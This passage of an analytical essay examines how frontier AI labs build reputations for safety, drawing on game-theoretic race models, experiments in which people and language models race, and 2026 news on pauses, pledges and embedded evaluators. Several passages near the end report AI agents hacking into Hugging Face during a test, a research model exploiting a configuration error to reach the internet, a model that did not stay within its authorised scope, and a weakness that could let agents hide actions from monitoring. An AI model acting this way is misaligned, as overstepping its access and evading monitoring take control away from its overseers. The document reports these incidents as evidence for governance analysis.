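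A warning is less convincing if the lab may have chosen which test results to publish. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, and a test gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result from a single test should raise the rival's estimate to about 43%. If the rival suspects that the lab ran five independent tests and would have published any alarming result, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. A lab that wants to be believed should therefore announce its tests in advance and publish all the results.

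The model's second remedy is verification. A warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself, because the lab then has little room to exaggerate. The lab could give the rival's researchers, or evaluators both labs trust, enough access to repeat the main tests. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending early signs of misbehaviour by AI systems to an independent working group on loss of control. If such a group also received the reassuring results, the lab could no longer support its warning with selected evidence.

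Labs may fail to act even on a warning that everyone believes. In the early-warning model's "hysteresis trap", labs are afraid of losing their position in the race, so they wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Suppose a safety project costs a lab 1 and would prevent a loss of 5. Without competition, the lab should start the project once it thinks the chance of that loss is above 20%. If the lab would also lose 2 in position by starting alone, the threshold rises to 60%, and a warning that raises its estimate to 43% has no effect. If both labs started together and neither lost ground, the threshold would return to 20%.

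Some companies' policies allow a related comparison, in which a company judges its model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already create. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines this practice. Companies may accept a series of small increases in risk that add up, and they may lack the information to assess rivals' models. The comparison can also miss dangers that arise when people use two models together.

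Governments can have the same problem. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Evidence about China's progress or intentions might answer that objection, but more evidence about the danger would not. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a leader chooses safety once reliable monitoring confirms that its rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time. An inspection that found the rival close behind would not reassure the leader.

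## Few encounters and very large prizes

Suppose outsiders could see everything a lab does. Its reputation would still restrain an opportunistic lab only while keeping that reputation was worth more than giving it up. The temptation is what the lab gains at once by abandoning the conduct its reputation rests on, and it must not exceed the discounted value of being trusted later:

temptation ≤ value of trust per round × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

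Here δ is the discount factor and n is the number of rounds left. If trust is worth 1 per round and δ is 0.9, staying trusted has the following value.

| Rounds still to come | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying trusted | 0.90 | 1.71 | 2.44 | 3.10 | 5.86 | 9 |

A lab with a single chance to gain 3 by breaking its word therefore keeps its word only if four or more rounds are left. It always breaks its word for a prize of 20, because even an endless future of trust is worth only 9. To refuse that prize, it would need both an endless future and a discount factor above about 0.95.

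These figures assume that the audience always notices a breach and never forgives it. If it notices only half of all breaches, each value in the table halves, and the lab needs 11 further rounds instead of four to resist a temptation of 3. The table can also overstate the value of trust near a known end. An audience that expects opportunists to give in may withdraw its trust early, as the chain store's last three challengers did.

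### Four ways the discipline fails

**The race may end before anyone has learned much.** Reputation models usually assume many rounds. In the earlier testing example, a lab whose clients start out sceptical may need up to 13 rounds to convince them, and it earns nothing from its reputation until then. Suppose it has ten rounds left and clients will trust it only after the first six. The remaining four rounds of trust are worth about 1.6 to it today, compared with 3.10 if they came immediately. A new lab can therefore have too little reason to build a reputation, even when an established lab has enough reason to keep one.

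**The stakes may jump in a single round.** The models above, except Sobel's, assume that players repeat the same stage game. Suppose a prize of 20 will come up ten rounds from now. If only a trusted lab can seize it, the prize at first improves the lab's behaviour. Staying trusted is then worth about 12.5, with 5.5 from the nine rounds in between and 7.0 from the discounted prize. The lab therefore resists temptations it would otherwise accept. Sobel's dishonest adviser behaves well for the same reason.

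If the lab can seize the prize without anyone's trust, that trust is valuable only in the rounds before the prize. The lab then gives in to a temptation of 3 once the prize is four or fewer rounds away. A technical breakthrough that everyone expects could therefore weaken restraint before it happens.

**The winner may no longer need anyone's trust.** Reputation works only if the audience can still reward or harm the player. A lab or state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could resist it, would lose nothing by being distrusted. Trust would be worth zero to it in each round, and so zero in total, however many rounds followed. More patience could lead a player that values trust to turn down a prize of 20, but it would make no difference to a player that doesn't. A winner that still depended on suppliers, staff or a government would have something to lose,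 though perhaps not much. If trust were worth 0.2 per round to it, an endless future of trust would be worth 1.8.

**A disaster may end the game.** The table assumes that the players' actions don't affect the discount factor. If racing by other labs adds a 20% chance per round of a disaster that ends the game, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. An endless future of trust is then worth only about 2.6, and the lab gives in even to a temptation of 3. A more dangerous race therefore weakens reputation as a reason for restraint, although it may strengthen other reasons.

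The calculation changes if the danger comes from the lab's own breach. Suppose the lab earns 10 per round whether or not anyone trusts it, so its future is worth 90. If a breach had a 30% chance of ending the game, the lab would lose 27 on average by committing it, more than the prize of 20. Self-preservation would then restrain the lab even though reputation could not. Outsiders would need to know how dangerous the lab thinks the breach is, and they could learn little about that from its record of keeping promises.

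### What counts as one encounter

The number of rounds a lab plays depends on what its audience counts as an encounter. Suppose a lab releases three models a year, begins one very large training run a year and makes one important safety decision a week. Thirteen rounds would take more than four years if the audience counts releases, thirteen years if it counts training runs and three months if it counts safety decisions.

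The weekly count of decisions helps the lab only if outsiders see each decision and each one is a fresh choice. If managers adopt a policy in January and staff apply it fifty times, observers learn about only one choice.

Dividing time into shorter periods barely changes what trust is worth. If trust is worth 1 a year and the yearly discount factor is 0.9, an endless future of trust is worth 9 when counted in years and about 9.4 when counted in months. The temptation to cut corners can change, though, because it depends on how quickly clients find out. Suppose a lab gains 20 a year by cutting corners. If clients find out only once a year, the lab can gain 20 before they respond, and its reputation doesn't restrain it. If they find out within a month, it can gain only about 1.7, far less than staying trusted is worth.

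For the temptation test, an encounter lasts from a breach until the audience responds. Frequent inspections can divide one irresistible temptation into many small ones, unless the prize arrives all at once, such as a finished system that decides the race. In that case, inspectors would have to detect the preparations early enough for the audience to act.

### Starting with small stakes

Partners who distrust each other can sometimes choose how much to risk. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a long partnership in which neither side knows the other's type. The partners jointly decide how much is at stake, and each then decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson shows that only one equilibrium, in which the partners begin with small stakes, satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation.

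Two labs might begin by exchanging safety test results, then let each other's inspectors into one data centre, then pause a minor training run together, and only later pause a major one. A betrayal at the start would do little damage, so even a pessimistic lab might risk the first step.

Small stakes reveal a partner's type only if an opportunist prefers to betray early. Suppose that at full stakes trust is worth 1 per round and a betrayal gains an opportunist 20, and that both amounts shrink in proportion to the stakes. An opportunist who betrays now gains 20 times the current stakes. One who waits a round gains 21 times the next round's stakes, 20 from the betrayal and 1 from the extra round of trust, all discounted by 0.9. The opportunist will therefore wait if the stakes are about to grow by more than 5.8%, because 20 ÷ (0.9 × 21) is about 1.058.

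If the stakes jumped from a tenth to their full size, the opportunist would therefore cooperate in the trial and betray afterwards. To remove its reason to wait, the partners would have to spread the increase over 41 rounds. More frequent rounds wouldn't shorten the increase as long as a betrayal still gained 20. If twelve rounds replaced each one, the stakes could grow by only about 0.46% per round, and reaching full size would take just as long.

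When both sides have doubts, an opportunist that waits also risks being betrayed first. In this example, that risk would let the stakes rise faster at the beginning. Watson likewise finds that partnerships with uncertainty on one side differ qualitatively from those with uncertainty on both.

Laboratory evidence supports the general strategy. *One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a 2006 study by James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson of a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which the experimenters could divide a fixed total stake between the rounds. In both theory and experiment, the best division put the larger stakes in the second round. The paper's own experiment found that raising the stakes gradually can help people coordinate when the stakes are high.

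An AI race may not leave enough time to raise the stakes gradually. In the example above, the stakes could rise by only about 76% in ten rounds, so labs that expected a decisive system by then would have to begin at 57% of full stakes. Labs also need control over the stakes. They can decide how many inspectors to admit, but not how valuable a decisive system will be. If its value far exceeds anything they have risked before, the earlier steps are weak evidence of what either lab will do at the last one.

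### A race model with a near or distant prize

Earlier theory reached a similar conclusion without using types. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers need W rounds of safe work to achieve supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a safe player gives up 1 unit of payoff and advances at normal speed. An unsafe player gives up nothing and advances at speed *s*, set at 1.5 in the main examples. The players divide a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize *B* of 10,000. A player that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything.

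The model has a population of 100 virtual players, who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they play tit-for-tat.

When W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the regular benefit of 4, so the players are effectively competing only for the prize. Two safe players share it and earn B/2W each per round. Two unsafe players also share it but finish sooner, so each earns (1 − p) × sB/2W. Both are therefore better off playing safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when the speed s is 1.5.

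But an unsafe player facing a safe one wins the whole prize. If half of the other players are safe and half unsafe, safe play earns more only if the risk p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, players do best collectively by playing safe but learn to play unsafe. Adding competitors widens this range, because at least one of them is more likely to play unsafe and win.

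Conditional safety does not help when the prize is near. A conditionally safe player falls behind in the first round. It then retaliates by matching its unsafe rival's speed, but this is too late to close the gap, so it finishes behind and gets none of the prize.

Han and colleagues also consider a penalty that resembles a lost reputation, in which players whose unsafe conduct is discovered lose the regular benefit in every later round. This doesn't change the result when the prize is near, because the loss in the temptation test is at most 400 (100 rounds at 4 each), against a prize of 10,000.

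When W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and the regular benefit matters much more. Han, Pereira and colleagues found in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019) that conditional safety can then discourage unsafe play even if outsiders rarely detect it. They warn that announcements of imminent artificial general intelligence could themselves reduce safety, because developers respond to how close they think the prize is.

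A sanction that slows a rival down can work even when the prize is near. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe players can reduce an unsafe opponent's speed by reducing their own by the same amount. If the reduction is large enough to stop the opponent and the prize is very large, safe play gains the advantage wherever it is better for everyone. The sanction can also suppress fast development when the risk is worth taking under the model's assumptions.

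*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports that unsafe play becomes less common when a few players have many more connections than the rest, but not when each player competes with its neighbours on a regular grid.

These models support the temptation test only indirectly. Their players copy successful strategies and don't form beliefs about each other's types, so the results concern reciprocity. The figures for speed, risk and prize are assumptions. The basic model also counts only the developers' payoffs, so its estimates of when risk-taking benefits society are hard to apply to a technology that could harm everyone.

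### People in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a race of this kind on people recruited online, 340 of whom completed it. Each represented a company and played a single race against one anonymous opponent. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The instructions wrongly gave the average as ten.

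A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. Against a safe opponent, a safe choice earned 1 point and an unsafe one 2.4. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe choice earned 0.6 points and an unsafe one 2. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

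Over nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and still chose it 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. One was that participants would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and the other concerned their attitudes to risk. The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10%. Participants in it acted significantly less safely on average, but the difference was not significant in regressions covering the rounds after the first.

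The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis. For players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of making an unsafe one were about 80% higher if the opponent had just been unsafe. The type of regression planned in advance gave a smaller estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This was statistically significant only if the analysis took account of the player's first choice. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated odds fell with each step behind. The researchers caution that none of these associations isolates the effect of one round on the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened before.

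One result bears on reputation. Participants who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later, although the association was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. An opponent could therefore have learned something about a player from their early choices, but nobody measured what opponents believed. Players who answered an unsafe choice with another might have revised their opinion of the rival, retaliated, or tried to keep up. They had no reputation to protect beyond the current race, because no later opponent would see their record.

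### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared 60 sequences of choices from each model with the human data. The table gives the average share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
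| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages could behave differently. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Opus 5 instead responded to risk, choosing the unsafe move in nearly every low-risk round and the safe move in nearly every high-risk one. Its opponent followed the same rule, so their moves matched and Claude Opus 5 appeared to be copying.

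The link between falling behind and unsafe choices also varied by model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 87% and 84%. The experiment did not assign positions at random, and unsafe choices move a player ahead, so these comparisons can't show how position affects choices.

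The comparison also shows roughly how quickly an observer could recognise a type. Given five rounds of play, a simple classifier correctly identified which of eight groups (the seven models and the people) the player belonged to 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time, but people only 33% of the time. Five rounds may therefore be enough to identify a player with rigid habits but too few to identify a more varied one. A rival lab would find the task harder, because it would not have the many labelled examples that the classifier learned from.

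It is unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Small changes in how they presented the race also changed play. The results therefore describe particular models under particular instructions, and are weak evidence of how AI companies behave.

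Those instructions could make language models useful for a proper test of reputation. When Pham and colleagues told models how much risk their company's executive liked to take, the boldest description produced unsafe play 50 to 98 percentage points more often than the most cautious one. An experimenter could use such instructions to make some players always play safe, hide which ones they were, and ask opponents after each round how likely they thought they were to be facing one. The experimenter could then vary the size of the final prize and the number of later opponents who would see the record, to show whether the other players protect a reputation when it is worth more than what they would gain by playing unsafely.

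## What frontier labs gain from a name for safety or for speed

In the race experiments, only a player's opponents in that race saw the player's record. A real lab is observed by customers, staff, investors, governments and rivals, who see different parts of its conduct and want different things from it.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats every visible act by a developer as a possible signal. Rosenstock asks, among other things, how easily a developer could send the signal without behaving as it implies, and who receives it. The same act can mean different things to employees and to a regulator. Rosenstock also warns that a signal may lose its meaning once developers know that others reward it.

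### Customers who trust and customers who check

A company that builds its business on an AI model can check how safe the model is, but checking takes time and money. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and models how it develops when users and developers interact for ten rounds. In its main examples, a developer gains 4 per round when a user adopts its system. Making the system safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, while an unsafe developer incurs a penalty instead. The user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

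Some users always adopt and never check. Others check every round and stop using a system once they find it unsafe. A third group starts the same way but, after three safe rounds in a row, checks only a quarter of the time.

Suppose the penalty is only 0.1. An unsafe developer then earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. But a user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first round, so the developer earns an average of 0.39 per round from that user. If every user is willing to try the system, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one only when more than about 89% of users never check. A small share of users who check can therefore protect the rest by making safety more profitable.

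Once all developers are safe, though, those careful customers have a reason to stop checking, because checks cost money and find nothing. In the simulations with this low penalty, developers quickly became safe when checking was cheap. When a check cost 0.5, safety repeatedly rose and collapsed. When it cost 1, customers stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most customers then abandoned the technology.

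In the model, safe development costs 0.5 more than unsafe development, so a penalty above 0.5 makes it the more profitable choice even if nobody checks. But if everyone refuses to adopt, no penalty can bring customers back, because a developer without customers gains nothing by spending on safety.

A lab's failures may damage its customers' reputations without damaging its own. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice. The agency's reputation suffers, but in Tsoy's main model the provider of the underlying language model loses nothing directly. The provider gains from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

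How much the provider gains depends on its bargaining power. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, has half the bargaining power, and collects safety data whose usefulness to clients grows with the square root of the amount. If the clients also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the clients to invest more than would maximise that profit.

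Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and lets clients see how much the provider has invested. Bashir and colleagues likewise assume that a check always reveals whether a system is safe. Business customers should therefore reward protection against ordinary failures, which they can notice and which harm their own business. They have less reason to pay a lab to prevent a catastrophe that would harm them just as much if another lab caused it. Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how much extra real customers pay for safety.

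Customers also bear part of the burden of restraint. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. It covers a "takeoff" from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the main scenario, which uses judgements by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

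The lab could instead do only safety research at first, then follow its usual development path. Because its stock of chips keeps growing, a lab that starts development a year late can match the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of this policy reduces the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only about as productive as the policy requires. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, but all of the value of the first two years. A customer that plans years ahead might accept that, but one that needs a better model this year would go to a competitor.

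### What staff and investors reward

Employees can see much of what a lab hides from its customers, and they can leave or speak out. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, notes that Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about existential threats. Staff can therefore penalise a lab for moving fast even if it has a reputation for safety.

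The same report describes a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the silence of OpenAI's remaining staff is less reassuring to outsiders. If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals show only that it enforces its confidentiality rules.

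These individual accounts don't show how many people a lab gains or loses because of its record on safety. Pay, colleagues and interesting work also affect where researchers go.

Investors have more reason to reward speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. A lab with such large bills needs revenue soon, whatever its managers think about the risks.

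Investors would also lose money if an accident led to lawsuits or forced the lab to stop training. They should therefore value precautions that protect the lab, though not necessarily those that protect everyone else. The estimate shows how much money depends on growth, but it doesn't measure how investors react when a lab slows down.

### What rivals do when one lab slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in the same 18-month takeoff. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. If all three are level, each has a one in three chance, while a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

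Each lab considers only its own third of the loss its haste may cause. Gan measures the value of a month's delay by how much it reduces the total hazard, which determines the probability of catastrophe. A racing lab delays another month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would delay for a reduction of only 0.0025.

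The table shows what happens when one lab holds back and the other two respond. When no lab holds back, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's share | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

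One lab acting alone thus achieves less than a third of the reduction that a common rule would. However, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Rivals in this model know exactly what the restrained lab will do and never meet it again, so the table shows what restraint achieves without reputation. A reputation for restraint could improve these figures only by changing what rivals expect to get in return for slowing down. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which could reward a careful lab or draw it back into racing. The 75% risk is an assumption. If it were 25% instead, a common rule would still reduce the risk to about 4%.

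### A military customer and a refused contract term

Governments are a difficult audience because they can be a lab's regulator and customer at once. In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the department did so because Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns.

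Two courts then disagreed about the Department's motives. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California blocked one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a specific contract term, and found no connection with the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

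The evidence that persuaded the appeals court might have impressed an employee worried about misuse, who could take it as a sign that Anthropic keeps to its limits. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two examples: Anthropic's model Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department was concerned that Anthropic's product might fail during an operation and that people would die as a result.

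Anthropic could also lose customers who don't object to its limits. Earlier in the year, the Department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. Mondaq advises that contractors don't need to remove the products without written direction from a contracting officer, but a cautious contractor might switch anyway. The appeals ruling therefore gives some businesses a reason to avoid Anthropic even if they trust it more than before.

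The first refusal is ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's type. An opportunist might also have refused if it expected the Department to back down and hoped to please its own staff. Anthropic's decision to fight in court after the designation is somewhat stronger evidence, since by then it knew it could lose government business over its position, but an opportunist confident of winning might have done the same. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that Anthropic was challenging the appeals ruling.

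This evidence also concerns only limits on use. A company could refuse to let the military use its models in certain ways and still race to build more powerful ones, so a rival would learn little from such a refusal about whether Anthropic would pause development.

### Promises that every lab can sign

Joint pledges are weak evidence of a developer's type because an opportunist has little reason not to sign. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and transparency. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

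The companies all sent the same signal by signing, and differences between them showed when they had to produce evidence. But the scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights without disclosing that it had would also have scored badly.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that would identify intolerable levels of risk, and to hold back models that they could not keep below those levels. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published policies, including some that were not among the original 16. Publishing a framework is easy for an opportunist, especially if it can choose its own thresholds. The promise to hold back models is harder to keep, but it is tested only when a company finds that a valuable model exceeds those thresholds.

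The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is weaker evidence still. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so a company that cared only about its standing with the White House would have signed too.

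Even sincere compliance with the accord might reduce risk less than expected. Suppose it led all three labs in Gan's racing model to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Development would be safer at any given speed, so the labs would race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

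### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor report, explained that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

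Critics can call Anthropic's change a broken promise. A lab committed to pausing whatever its rivals did would never have made it, so observers can now rule out that Anthropic is that type of lab. The old promise had also earned Anthropic trust for years without its having to go through a long pause.

A more favourable reading is that Anthropic was candid about what it would do in a race. An opportunist could have left the promise in place until the decisive moment and then broken it, as Sobel's dishonest adviser does. By withdrawing it early, Anthropic gave others time to stop relying on it. But an opportunist might also withdraw a promise early if it feared that investors or regulators would later accuse it of deception.

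A promise to pause can also fail for reasons unrelated to character. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a lab that promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling and to reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late. Without new safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months of safety research using all the lab's computing power, and the lab has at most 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12-month delay it allows itself. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), even the most committed lab would have to break one of the promises.

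Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so an outsider who sees a lab abandon a safety promise can't be sure whether the lab has revealed its type or learned that the promise was impossible to keep. Anthropic could have reduced this doubt by publishing what evidence would make it pause and how large a lead it would consider significant.

The wording of the condition matters more to a rival than the motive. A policy that depends on having a lead doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back if a close competitor did the same, so a competitor willing to pause would still need a separate assurance that Anthropic would pause too.

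### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in two months. Its post of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two developments as background. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Axios reported that the pause was two weeks long and applied to training for deployment.

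In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing.

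The pauses are only weak evidence that OpenAI is committed to restraint, though they may look like a large sacrifice for a company in a close race. A model that can reach the internet without permission endangers the company too, and OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An opportunistic lab that cared only about lawsuits and lost customers would probably also have paused. If 90% of such labs would have paused, along with every lab committed to restraint, an observer who thought OpenAI 30% likely to be committed should raise that estimate only to 32%.

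Short pauses may also set a lab back less than they seem to. In Gan's racing model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab that stopped all capability research for 11 days at the start of takeoff would finish only about four days late, because by the end it would have enough chips to make up the missed work in four days. Its odds of winning the prize against any one rival would fall by about 1%. Near the end of takeoff, the same pause would delay the lab by nearly the full 11 days and reduce its odds by almost 3%, which is still a small enough loss for an opportunist to accept easily.

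Outsiders can learn more from the work done during a pause than from its length, provided that someone independent checks it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified the fixes.

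The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more expensive, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a model it had already built. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If every lab committed to safety would have done this, but only half of opportunists would have, a 30% estimate that OpenAI is committed to safety should rise to 46%.

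But half may be too low. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and after the summer's incidents, another incident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI could provide clearer evidence of restraint by holding back a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people.

### Opening the doors to evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also publicly supported embedded evaluation, so the announcements did little to distinguish one lab from another. Outsiders can learn more by comparing the access that each lab then gave.

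Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that six METR employees would have similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would not see user data, legal material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing, but could ask it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand.

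On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord was easier to meet than Altman's pledge, and an audience that remembered only the accord would think OpenAI had kept its word. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it could still provide the promised access.

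Anthropic therefore has the stronger record on this pledge so far. Part of the difference may reflect how much each lab had to give up rather than its type. Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the past year, and a lab gives up less by extending existing arrangements than by setting up new ones.

Access alone doesn't make the signal hard to fake. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who control what they publish, have no other significant business with the lab, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks labs to admit several organisations and let them report disagreements. A lab that only wanted to appear open to scrutiny would want to avoid these conditions, because they make it harder to choose a friendly evaluator or suppress an unwelcome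 result.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also raises the problem that evaluators with good access may achieve little if their findings don't influence a lab's decisions. The best evidence about a lab's type would come after a critical report on a model it wanted to release, because a careful lab would delay the model while an opportunist would look for reasons to continue. A report that clears the model tells outsiders about the model, but can't show how the lab would have responded to a critical one.

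Formosa Deportiva quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators. If the labs pay them, even an honest evaluator may be less convincing to regulators and rivals.

### Spending as a warning to rivals

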